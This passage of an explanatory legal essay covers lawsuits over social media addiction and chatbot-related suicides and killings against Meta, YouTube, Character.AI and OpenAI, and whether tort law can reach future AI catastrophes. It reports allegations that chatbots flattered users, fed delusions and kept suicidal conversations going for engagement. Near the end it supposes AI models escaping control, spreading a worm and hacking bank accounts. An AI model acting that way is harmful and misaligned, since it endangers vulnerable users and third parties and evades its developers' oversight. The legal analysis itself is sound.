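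Higher courts have not settled the question. Anderson v. TikTok (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died after trying a choking "challenge". A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not cover them. But treating a feed as the company's own speech strengthens its First Amendment defense. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a platform's editorial choices about its feed, but left open whether that protection extends to an algorithm that responds only to user behavior.

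### The Los Angeles verdict

In November 2025, Kuhl refused to end the cases before trial and sent three of them to bellwether trials, as Atkins reported in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (2025). The first plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine, and said her addiction to them had worsened her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap settled with her before trial, according to Engadget's *Jury rules against Meta and YouTube in social media addiction case*.

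Her lawyers focused on features such as endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and notifications. They also showed the jury internal documents. In one, from 2018, Instagram staff wrote that to "win big with teens" the company had to bring them in as "tweens", although its rules required users to be at least 13. Meta blamed her difficult home life for her problems, and YouTube's owner, Google, denied that YouTube was a social media site.

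On March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent and found that they had failed to warn of the risks. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70%, and punitive damages of $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube. One juror said, "We wanted them to feel it", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta's share comes to

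0.7 × $3 million + $2.1 million = $4.2 million,

which the company takes in about every 11 minutes. Both companies said they would appeal, and an appeal would give a higher court the chance to rule on Kuhl's distinction between design and content.

The award matters mainly because of the other cases. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports thousands of similar suits. Two thousand awards of $6 million would cost the companies $12 billion, though that many are unlikely because the next plaintiffs will have different histories and each must prove what caused their own illness. Two more of Kuhl's bellwether cases were due to follow.

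### New Mexico and the other states

A state can sue under its consumer-protection laws without proving why a particular child became ill. These laws prohibit companies from misleading the public and let courts impose a penalty for each violation. New Mexico sued Meta in 2023 after investigators posed as children on its apps and received sexual messages. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state had accused Meta of knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms (Good Morning America, 2026). At the state's maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty represents 75,000 violations.

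Another 29 states had sued Meta together in 2023. Some of their claims relied on a federal law that requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. California also used its Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets courts forbid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. In June 2026, Gonzalez Rogers let the claims go to trial, and four of the states began their trial in Oakland on August 18. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reported that Meta had calculated that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely if not impossible. Meta settled after eight days, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify. The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement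 sending over $1 billion to Texas*.

Meta will pay 47 states and several territories at least $12.1 billion over ten years. It will owe another $5 billion if YouTube and TikTok accept similar restrictions and together pay a matching sum. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion. The maximum for the 47 states is equal to

$17.1 billion / $201 billion × 365 ≈ 31 days

of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

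The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during school hours;
- no visible counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
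- the option of a feed that no algorithm has personalized.

If rival platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit drops to one hour and the night block grows to nine hours. Meta also has to detect users who lie about their age. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's records and can report concerns to the state attorneys general.

The families in Los Angeles had proposed safer designs like these, which no jury there could order, and legislators had debated them for years. But the personalized feed remains the default, parents can lift the time limits, and teenagers can move to another app. The terms do not set a legal standard of care in places that did not take part, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta also still faces suits by individuals and school districts (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

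### Whether lawsuits discourage safety research

The states' investigation began after a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked Meta's internal studies to the Wall Street Journal in 2021. One study found that 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Other companies could try to avoid the risk of such leaks by not doing safety research, in which case lawsuits would make their products more dangerous.

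Some evidence suggests that Meta drew that conclusion. In 2025, current and former employees told Congress that after the leak, Meta's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on young people's safety and well-being in its virtual reality division since 2022. That October, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "block" or "limit" findings about teenagers to reduce its liability. Meta called this routine legal advice, but the judge applied the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege, so the advice became further evidence for the plaintiffs.

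Some of Meta's caution came earlier and may have had more to do with bad publicity than with lawsuits. In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to a court filing by school districts, Meta stopped the project, and an employee compared keeping quiet about the results to what tobacco companies had done. Meta says the study's method was flawed.

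An example with invented figures shows when ignorance pays. Suppose a $1 million study could reveal whether a feature harms children, and there is a 20% chance that it does. If the company never checks, a harmful feature will cost it $50 million in damages. If it checks and keeps the feature anyway, punitive damages raise the bill to $150 million. Removing the feature would cost $60 million in lost advertising. The company's expected costs are

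- without the study: 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million;
- with the study: $1 million + 0.2 × $60 million = $13 million.

The company would expect to pay less without the study. If removing the feature cost only $20 million, the study would lower the expected cost to $5 million, and the company would want it. So the objection is most convincing when a dangerous feature is also very profitable, as the families say endless scrolling is.

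The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a version of this problem for chemicals in "Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products" (1997). The manufacturer is often the only party that could afford the research that plaintiffs need to prove causation, so if it does none, it may never lose a case. Wagner proposed making manufacturers liable for failing to test. In the example, if a company that never checked also faced $150 million in damages, its expected cost without the study would be $30 million, so it would do the study.

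Courts already expect companies to test their products to some extent. The judges in Borel expected this of asbestos manufacturers, and the families suing in Los Angeles accused social media companies of failing to test some features and ignoring the results of tests they did run. But a jury can be angrier about an internal memo describing harm than about a study the company never ran, and a plaintiff without such a memo still has to prove causation.

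A duty to report is not enough by itself. American companies must tell a federal agency within 24 hours when they learn of a defect in a consumer product that could create a substantial hazard. Chemical companies have a similar duty, which DuPont broke over PFOA. Such rules punish concealment, but as Polinsky and Shavell argued in 2012, companies have less reason to investigate risks if they must disclose whatever they find. The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids this problem by requiring the largest platforms to assess their risks to children and to users' mental health every year and to pay for an independent audit. Platforms that do not comply can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide revenue.

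Another option is to keep some safety research out of court. In 2005, Congress protected the reports on medical errors that hospitals send to outside safety organizations, though not the patients' own records. A similar privilege for social media companies might have led to more studies, but it would also have let them hide the results from the families and the states. Such a privilege would be reasonable only for companies that had to give the findings to a regulator with the power to act on them.

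Companies also cannot avoid all knowledge of harm by employing no safety researchers, because they need much of the same data to run their business and learn what keeps teenagers coming back. Snap surveyed users in 2018 about "streaks", which count how many days in a row two friends have exchanged messages. According to the complaint, over a third said it was extremely or very important to keep a streak going, and some called the stress "intolerable".

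## 2024–2026: lawsuits over harm from chatbots

Since October 2024, families have sued chatbot companies over suicides, delusions and killings, often with the same lawyers and the same theory of defective design as in the social media cases. Social media companies could argue that somebody else had written the posts that hurt children, but chatbot companies cannot easily make that argument because their own products generate the replies.

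### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded the Character.AI app in April 2023. Its users talk to characters that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until the summer of 2024. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he had fallen in love with one of them. He withdrew from his family and quit the basketball team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after that character asked him to come home to her.

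That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her statement to a Senate committee, describes the suit as the first wrongful-death case in the United States against an AI company over a suicide. The founders had left Google to start Character Technologies, and Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's technology. Garcia's claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

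The suit gave Garcia's lawyers access to messages Sewell wrote in his last minutes. She told the senators that she had not been allowed to read them herself because the company said they were trade secrets.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway denied most of the defendants' motions to dismiss, taking Garcia's allegations as true. She decided four main points:

- **Product.** The app was a product as far as the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of any real age check.
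- **Speech.** She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But the company could invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive speech.
- **Duty.** By releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.
- **Google.** It could be liable as the maker of a component and for aiding Character Technologies, because it had allegedly helped build the model into the app and its own employees had raised concerns about the technology in 2021.

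She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

Conway had found only that the defendants had not yet explained why the chatbot's outputs were protected speech, and the companies could have raised the argument again once there was evidence. Garcia's lawyers overstated the ruling. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) announced that the outputs "are not protected speech".

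Eric Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that the part of the ruling about Google might make any company that lets others build on its language model strictly liable for whatever they make. That would be a serious problem, as it was when chemical companies stopped supplying the makers of medical implants. But Goldman is probably more worried than he should be, because Conway relied on the allegation that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its model into the app, which is not true of a company that merely sells access to one.

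Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal right away. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Texas, Colorado and New York on undisclosed terms. As a result, no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind any other judge. The settlement fits a pattern Galanter described, in which a company that expects many similar suits pays to avoid a precedent. The ruling still helped later plaintiffs, who could cite a federal judge's opinion that a chatbot app can be a product.

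### Raine and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. He had discussed suicide at length with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims, including strict liability and negligence claims for both defective design and failure to warn. Another claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, could let a judge order changes to ChatGPT.

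The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become, but that ChatGPT continued them because OpenAI had put engagement ahead of safety. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Fortune (2025) that the case would test whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market". OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It added that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he first used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

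Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, the youngest 17 and the oldest 48. The plaintiffs in the other three said they had survived delusions that ChatGPT had caused or fed. In a petition to combine the cases, published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers say that all seven and Raine concern the same model, GPT-4o, and harm from April 2025 onward. They blame the same features in each case: a memory that stored intimate details, a humanlike manner, constant availability, prompts to keep talking, and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user.

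The families of those who died also accuse OpenAI of violating California's criminal law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A defendant who breaks a safety law is normally presumed negligent, so with this claim the families would not have to show what a reasonable AI company would have done. But the requirement that the act be deliberate is hard to apply to software. The families would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the encouragement, or persuade a judge that designing a chatbot to agree with everyone counts as deliberate.

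### One judge for 33 cases

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition and coordinated 12 cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines and First County Bank, which was suing over a killing in Connecticut, opposed it. They were probably worried about delay, because the order stopped new discovery motions and challenges to the complaints in every case until a permanent judge took over.

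For the other plaintiffs the savings were large. The petition estimated that preparing the first eight cases would require depositions of at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If the lawyers in eight separate cases had each questioned the same 20 employees, that would have meant

8 × 20 = 160 depositions

instead of 20. They expected to search terabytes of company records as well.

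By December 2026, the proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father says that after Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and led him to believe that a person of good character was bound to suffer. The father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This case will be harder for the families' lawyers to explain to a jury than one about flattery, since Stoic philosophy is also available in school libraries. Their better argument is that ChatGPT allegedly neither ended the conversation nor alerted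 anyone when Mathias then said he was thinking of suicide.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that people were plotting against him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in California state court. According to Fortune (2025), the suit was the first to blame a chatbot for a homicide and the first over a chatbot-related death to name Microsoft. Soelberg's own estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case because of the state case, but he refused in April 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). State and federal judges in California may therefore reach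 different conclusions about ChatGPT, as they did about Instagram.

### State attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia did the same, each in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. A ruling for OpenAI in one state would not end the other cases, and the states do not have to pay for eight separate investigations.

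The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They allege that the products encouraged suicide and violence and gave dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. They call several of OpenAI's assurances a façade, including its origins as a nonprofit, an unkept promise of computing power for safety research, and age ratings of 12 and 13 for its app. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. A mother had filed a proposed class action about children's data in federal court the day before. Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

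This approach avoids much of the difficulty in the families' cases because the states have to prove deception, as in New Mexico's suit against Meta, rather than what caused a particular death. OpenAI can reply that a word like "safe" is too vague to be a factual promise, and that it published warnings about its models' mistakes. Specific statements, such as the age ratings, will be harder to defend.

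### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Strict liability applies to products but usually not to services. A dentist, for example, is liable for a careless filling but not for one that fails despite proper care. OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI has some support from California's trial courts. Judge Kuhl rejected product liability for social media apps partly because an app gives each user something different, and that is even more true of a chatbot, which can discuss Stoicism with one person and write software for another. Goldman would go further and limit product liability to physical objects. He also thinks Conway's distinction between an app's defects and its ideas is illusory, because nobody can describe what is wrong with the app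 without discussing what it does.

The families answer that OpenAI supplies the same model to hundreds of millions of people, makes all the design decisions itself and could change the model for everybody overnight. Traynor gave similar reasons for adopting strict liability. The families can also point to features that have little to do with ideas, such as an age check, which works the same way whatever a teenager wants to discuss.

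The families could lose the argument that ChatGPT is a product and still win their cases, because they also claim negligence, which was enough for the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube. But winning that argument would let them use more evidence. To encourage repairs, California bars juries in negligence cases from treating a defendant's later safety improvements as proof that it had been careless. The state's highest court held in Ault v. International Harvester (1974) that this rule does not cover strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the families can therefore show jurors every safeguard OpenAI has added since and ask why it was not there before.

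### Whether its replies are protected speech

When Conway complained that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Goldman replied that speech is words strung together. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also objects to the ruling. A case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis cursory and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. In McCollum v. CBS (1988), for instance, a California appeals court dismissed a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne records.

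Osbourne's song, however, had a human author, and Osbourne had not been told that the listener was suicidal. Garcia's side argued that speech requires a person who means to express something, and that no one at Character Technologies chose the words Sewell read. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised a similar doubt about algorithms in a solo concurrence in Moody v. NetChoice.

The defendants in Garcia relied instead on users' right to hear what the chatbot said. Goldman sees the tactical appeal, since a company that does not call itself the speaker is in a better position in a defamation suit. But he finds it uncomfortable to celebrate a listener's rights when the listener was a child who died. The tactic also leaves out the company's own expression. A company could say that it carefully chose its chatbot's personality, which would strengthen its free-speech defense but also help the families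 prove that the sycophancy was deliberate.

Even if the replies are speech, the First Amendment does not protect all speech. In Commonwealth v. Carter (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld a young woman's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, largely by text message and phone. Minnesota's highest court held in State v. Melchert-Dinkel (2014) that the state could punish assisting a suicide but could not ban merely encouraging or advising one. A claim that ChatGPT gave a user practical help is therefore more likely to survive a First Amendment defense than a claim that it romanticized death.

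### Section 230

Section 230 is a weaker defense for chatbot companies than it was for social media companies. It covers information that somebody else provided, and neither the user nor any website wrote the sentences that ChatGPT produced. In 2023, during arguments in a case about YouTube, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect text an AI had generated. A company might answer that its model only recombines what it learned from other people's writing, or that the model is following the user's instructions. Those arguments might work when a chatbot quotes a web page, but they are much less convincing when it has spent months in intimate conversation with a user.

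National Law Review expects AI companies to try the defense anyway. They would have to be careful about also claiming that their chatbots' replies are the companies' own protected speech, a problem TikTok faced in 2024.

### Suicide, crime and causation

Courts have traditionally treated a suicide as the person's own independent act, which breaks the chain of causation between someone else's earlier carelessness and the death. But a hospital can be liable if it fails to watch a patient it knows to be suicidal, and in many states so can someone whose wrongdoing caused an impulse the victim could not control. The families need to show that their cases fit exceptions like these, or persuade judges that a foreseeable suicide should not break the chain.

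OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's history is aimed at the simpler question of whether he would have died anyway. Its own figures help both sides. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users had conversations that explicitly indicated suicidal planning or intent:

0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week.

Among so many people in distress, some will die whatever ChatGPT does, so a death after a long conversation does not show that the conversation caused it. Others are presumably alive because ChatGPT told them to call a crisis line. But the estimate means OpenAI cannot say that such conversations were unforeseeable. The transcripts are also unusually good evidence, because a jury in Raine could read what ChatGPT replied each time Adam Raine mentioned suicide, whereas a jury in a social media case has to guess how a feed affected a teenager.

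When a chatbot user kills someone else, the company can also blame the killer. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The general rule favors OpenAI, since people usually have no duty to control a stranger or warn his victims. California made an exception for psychotherapists in Tarasoff v. Regents (1976), after a patient told his therapist he meant to kill a young woman and then killed her. A therapist has a few dozen patients and a professional relationship with each. A similar duty for ChatGPT would require OpenAI to monitor hundreds of millions of private conversations and report some of them to the police, which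 many users would hate.

But a plaintiff who claims that the chatbot made the killer more dangerous does not need to establish a duty to warn. The bank makes this claim in the Connecticut case, alleging in its complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking". Even Polinsky and Shavell consider liability useful for protecting people who, like Suzanne Adams, were not users of the product.

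### What a safer chatbot would look like

The Raines argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes. This argument uses the consumer-expectation test from Barker v. Lull, which suits the Raines well because most parents who let a child use ChatGPT for homework do not expect it to discuss suicide with the child for months.

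Under the risk-benefit test, the parties would argue about alternative designs. The Raines can point out that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but did not use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That makes it difficult for OpenAI to call such blocking infeasible.

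AI companies can change how a language model behaves without knowing why it gives a particular reply. They may still say that language models do not fit this way of thinking, because an engineer can move a fuel tank but nobody wrote the line of code that produced the reply. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, and it did not need to understand any single reply to do so. A drug company can likewise lower a dose without knowing exactly how the drug works. Age checks, limits on long sessions and warnings to parents do not involve the inside of the model.

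The costs of a safeguard are a better defense. Suppose that a filter catches 95% of the 1.2 million users in danger each week and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. (The error rates are invented.) It would flag

0.95 × 1.2 million ≈ 1.1 million people correctly and

0.01 × 798.8 million ≈ 8 million people by mistake,

so only about one flagged user in eight would be in danger. Nobody would send the police to nine million homes a week. Ending every flagged conversation could also hurt someone who had nobody else to talk to. Showing a crisis line's number costs almost nothing when the filter is wrong, but according to OpenAI, ChatGPT did direct Adam Raine to help, again and again. The hard cases will be about measures in between, such as refusing to continue on one subject or alerting a parent, and about whether OpenAI tested them before it released GPT-4o.

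### Who brings the cases

Two organizations connect most of these suits. Tech Justice Law, formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, is a nonprofit that litigates and campaigns, funded largely by grants and donations. The Social Media Victims Law Center is a private law firm, founded in 2021, that works for contingency fees. Together they filed Garcia and the seven suits of November 2025. By then they had six cases pending against Character.AI, and according to the petition, the Raine complaint "built in large part on the Character.AI case findings". Galanter had hoped for this kind of organization.

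Commercial trial firms supply more money and staff. The Lanier Law Firm joined one of the November suits, Edelson's firm represents the Raines, and McKool Smith joined two of the four suits that Tech Justice Law filed in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) quotes a McKool Smith lawyer saying that "the AI arms race must be stopped", an unusual statement from a large commercial firm. These firms still need cases that pay, so a death with a complete written record is worth their investment, but a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone is not, because there would be no award to share.

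The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes the design of social media and AI, has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers. Its *Litigation Case Study* describes litigation as "a powerful tool in tech regulatory efforts" and predicts that precedents from *Raine* will affect all AI products. The families may have different priorities. A parent can want a public trial while the lawyers want a settlement, or the reverse. The Raines' opposition to coordination was an early sign that the plaintiffs do not all want the same thing.

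### What the companies changed

Character.AI announced new suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued. OpenAI published a post about improving ChatGPT's safeguards on the day the Raines sued, and introduced parental controls a month later. In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, the app's main purpose. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying few people still chose it.

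Safety features that companies announced on the day they were sued must already have been in development, so the announcements mainly show that the companies expected the lawsuits and wanted something to tell reporters. OpenAI's parental controls are better evidence that lawsuits influence what companies do. OpenAI had run ChatGPT for almost three years without them, and promised them a week after the Raines sued.

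The ban on open-ended chat for minors has too many possible causes to credit to any one. Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from it and six other companies in September, and California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October. The day before Character.AI announced the ban, two senators had introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. But a company that is being sued is unlikely to say that the lawsuit made it change its product. The suits had also contributed to the other pressures, since much of the press coverage was about the families' complaints, and Garcia and Matthew Raine had both testified to the Senate in September. Without the suits, some kind of law would probably have passed eventually, but it is hard to see why Character.AI would have given up its teenage users that autumn.

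Most of these changes protect minors. Six of the seven people in the November 2025 suits were adults, and neither parental controls nor a ban on teenage users would have helped them.

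## 2023–2026: whether tort law can reach AI disasters that have not happened

The families suing OpenAI and Character.AI could all point to a death or an illness. Many AI safety advocates worry more about disasters that have not happened, such as an AI model helping terrorists build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Nobody can claim compensation for those yet, and a bad enough disaster might leave no court to hear the claim. Judges developed tort law for injuries that had already happened, and they have allowed few exceptions.

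### No damages for risk alone

Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for a New York commuter railroad, spent about an hour each working day from 1985 to 1988 removing insulation from pipes, often covering himself in dust that contained asbestos. He began to fear cancer after attending a class on asbestos, and his experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease at between 1% and 5%. The railroad admitted negligence. But Buckley had no symptoms, and in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997) the Supreme Court ruled that he could not recover damages for his fear unless he developed symptoms.

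Economists would say that Buckley had already lost something. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, then a 3% chance of death is worth

0.03 × $10 million = $300,000.

Justice Stephen Breyer refused mostly for practical reasons. He thought judges and juries would struggle to tell real from exaggerated fear. About 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, so the number of claims could be enormous, and paying healthy people might leave less for those who later fell ill.

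The number of potential plaintiffs would be an even bigger problem for an AI disaster, since everybody alive could claim to be at risk. Otherwise, the rule makes more sense for asbestos than for AI. Buckley could still sue if he got cancer, so the railroad could expect to pay for at least some of the harm it did. A company that risks a global catastrophe can expect never to pay for most of the harm.

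Metro-North interpreted a federal statute on railroad workers, so state courts are free to disagree with it. Several have followed it anyway. A U.S. Department of Justice brief cites courts in Texas and Alabama that relied on the decision to reject similar claims under state law.

### Exceptions for fear and medical tests

California's rule is a little more generous. Firestone, which made tires near Salinas, promised the operators of a local landfill not to send them solvents, oils or other liquids, then sent large quantities. In 1984, four neighbors of the landfill found carcinogens in their well water. None had cancer, but the trial judge awarded them $800,000 for a lifelong fear of it.

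In *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co* (1993), the California Supreme Court held that healthy people can claim damages for fear of cancer only if reliable scientific opinion says they will more likely than not get it. They do not have to meet that test if the defendant acted with "oppression, fraud, or malice", which includes conscious disregard of other people's safety. The neighbors had some evidence of such disregard. A Firestone engineer had written rules for safe disposal in 1977, and a manager had dropped them because they cost too much.

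A plaintiff who believes there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe would by definition fail the ordinary test. The exception looks more promising, especially if a company's internal documents show that it knew the risk and went ahead. But the plaintiffs in these cases had already breathed or swallowed something dangerous, and a person worried about a future model has had no comparable exposure.

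People who are already ill can claim damages for fear of a worse illness. In *Norfolk & Western Railway Co. v. Ayers* (2003), six former railroad workers had asbestosis, and about one in ten people with that disease die of the cancer mesothelioma. The Supreme Court let the workers include their fear of cancer in their claim for pain and suffering if they could prove that the fear was "genuine and serious". Six years later, the Court threw out a $5 million award because the judge had not explained that condition to the jurors, according to Courthouse News' *High Court Overturns $5M Award to Worker*.

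Some states also make a careless company pay for medical tests before anyone is ill. The California court accepted this in Potter, where the trial judge had awarded the four neighbors $142,975 for monitoring. Buckley asked for $950 a year for 36 years, or

36 × $950 = $34,200,

and the Supreme Court refused. That was almost three times what one group of asbestos manufacturers had paid the average injured person. Breyer's opinion noted that state courts which allowed such claims had been uneasy about lump sums, and that some had preferred a supervised fund that would pay only for the tests themselves.

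The nearest AI equivalent to medical monitoring might be an order that a developer pay for independent testing of a model that had already put people in danger. That would be a stretch, because nobody has a test for dangerous models as reliable as the ones doctors use after asbestos exposure.

### Standing when the probability is small

A plaintiff who wants an injunction instead of money needs standing in federal court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they expected the government to intercept their calls to contacts abroad. The Supreme Court ruled against them, five to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that theirs depended on a speculative chain of five events, including the government targeting their contacts and a special court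 allowing it. If each event had an independent 80% chance of happening, the chance of all five would be about 33%.

Some of the plaintiffs had paid to travel abroad to talk in person. Alito replied that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. By this reasoning, an advocacy group could not gain standing by paying for protection against a hypothetical AI disaster.

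A suit over a future AI disaster would depend on a similar chain of events. The company has to train the model, the model has to be dangerous, the safeguards have to fail, and somebody usually has to misuse it. The Court is especially reluctant to guess what independent people will decide to do. But it conceded in a footnote to Clapper that a "substantial risk" of harm has sometimes been enough for standing.

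Plaintiffs have occasionally won standing with very small risks. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit heard a challenge by the Natural Resources Defense Council to a federal rule that allowed some continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By one estimate, the rule gave each person a 1-in-200,000 chance of getting a nonfatal skin cancer. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so the expected number of cases among them was

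500,000 / 200,000 = 2.5.

The court accepted that as an injury, but the group lost on the substance of the case. A year later, in a suit over tire-pressure warnings, the same court said it would look for both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm.

Adding up members in this way helps much less with a catastrophe. If members develop skin cancer independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. If an AI model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everybody, the expected number of deaths among the members is 500, far more than the expected number of skin cancers. But there is still a 99.9% chance that the model harms none of them, however many members the group recruits.

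TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021) made it harder to sue for money in federal court over a risk of future harm. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers, but it had sent only 1,853 of their reports to businesses. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 people had no standing because the risk that TransUnion would send their reports was not by itself a concrete harm. Greenberg Traurig notes that a person can still seek an injunction against a future harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". State courts do not have to follow these federal limits, which is one reason for advocates to sue there.

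### After a disaster someone survives

Suppose that an AI system does cause a serious accident. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, argue that ordinary negligence law already covers the developer. They imagine three cases:

- Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines.
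- A user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts.
- A criminal uses a model with poor safeguards to write a destructive worm.

The developer could plausibly be liable in each case if it had been careless. But it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which would normally defeat a negligence claim. That argument is much weaker for an industry whose leaders have warned the public about these dangers than for an individual engineer surprised by a strange failure. A plaintiff generally has to show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events.

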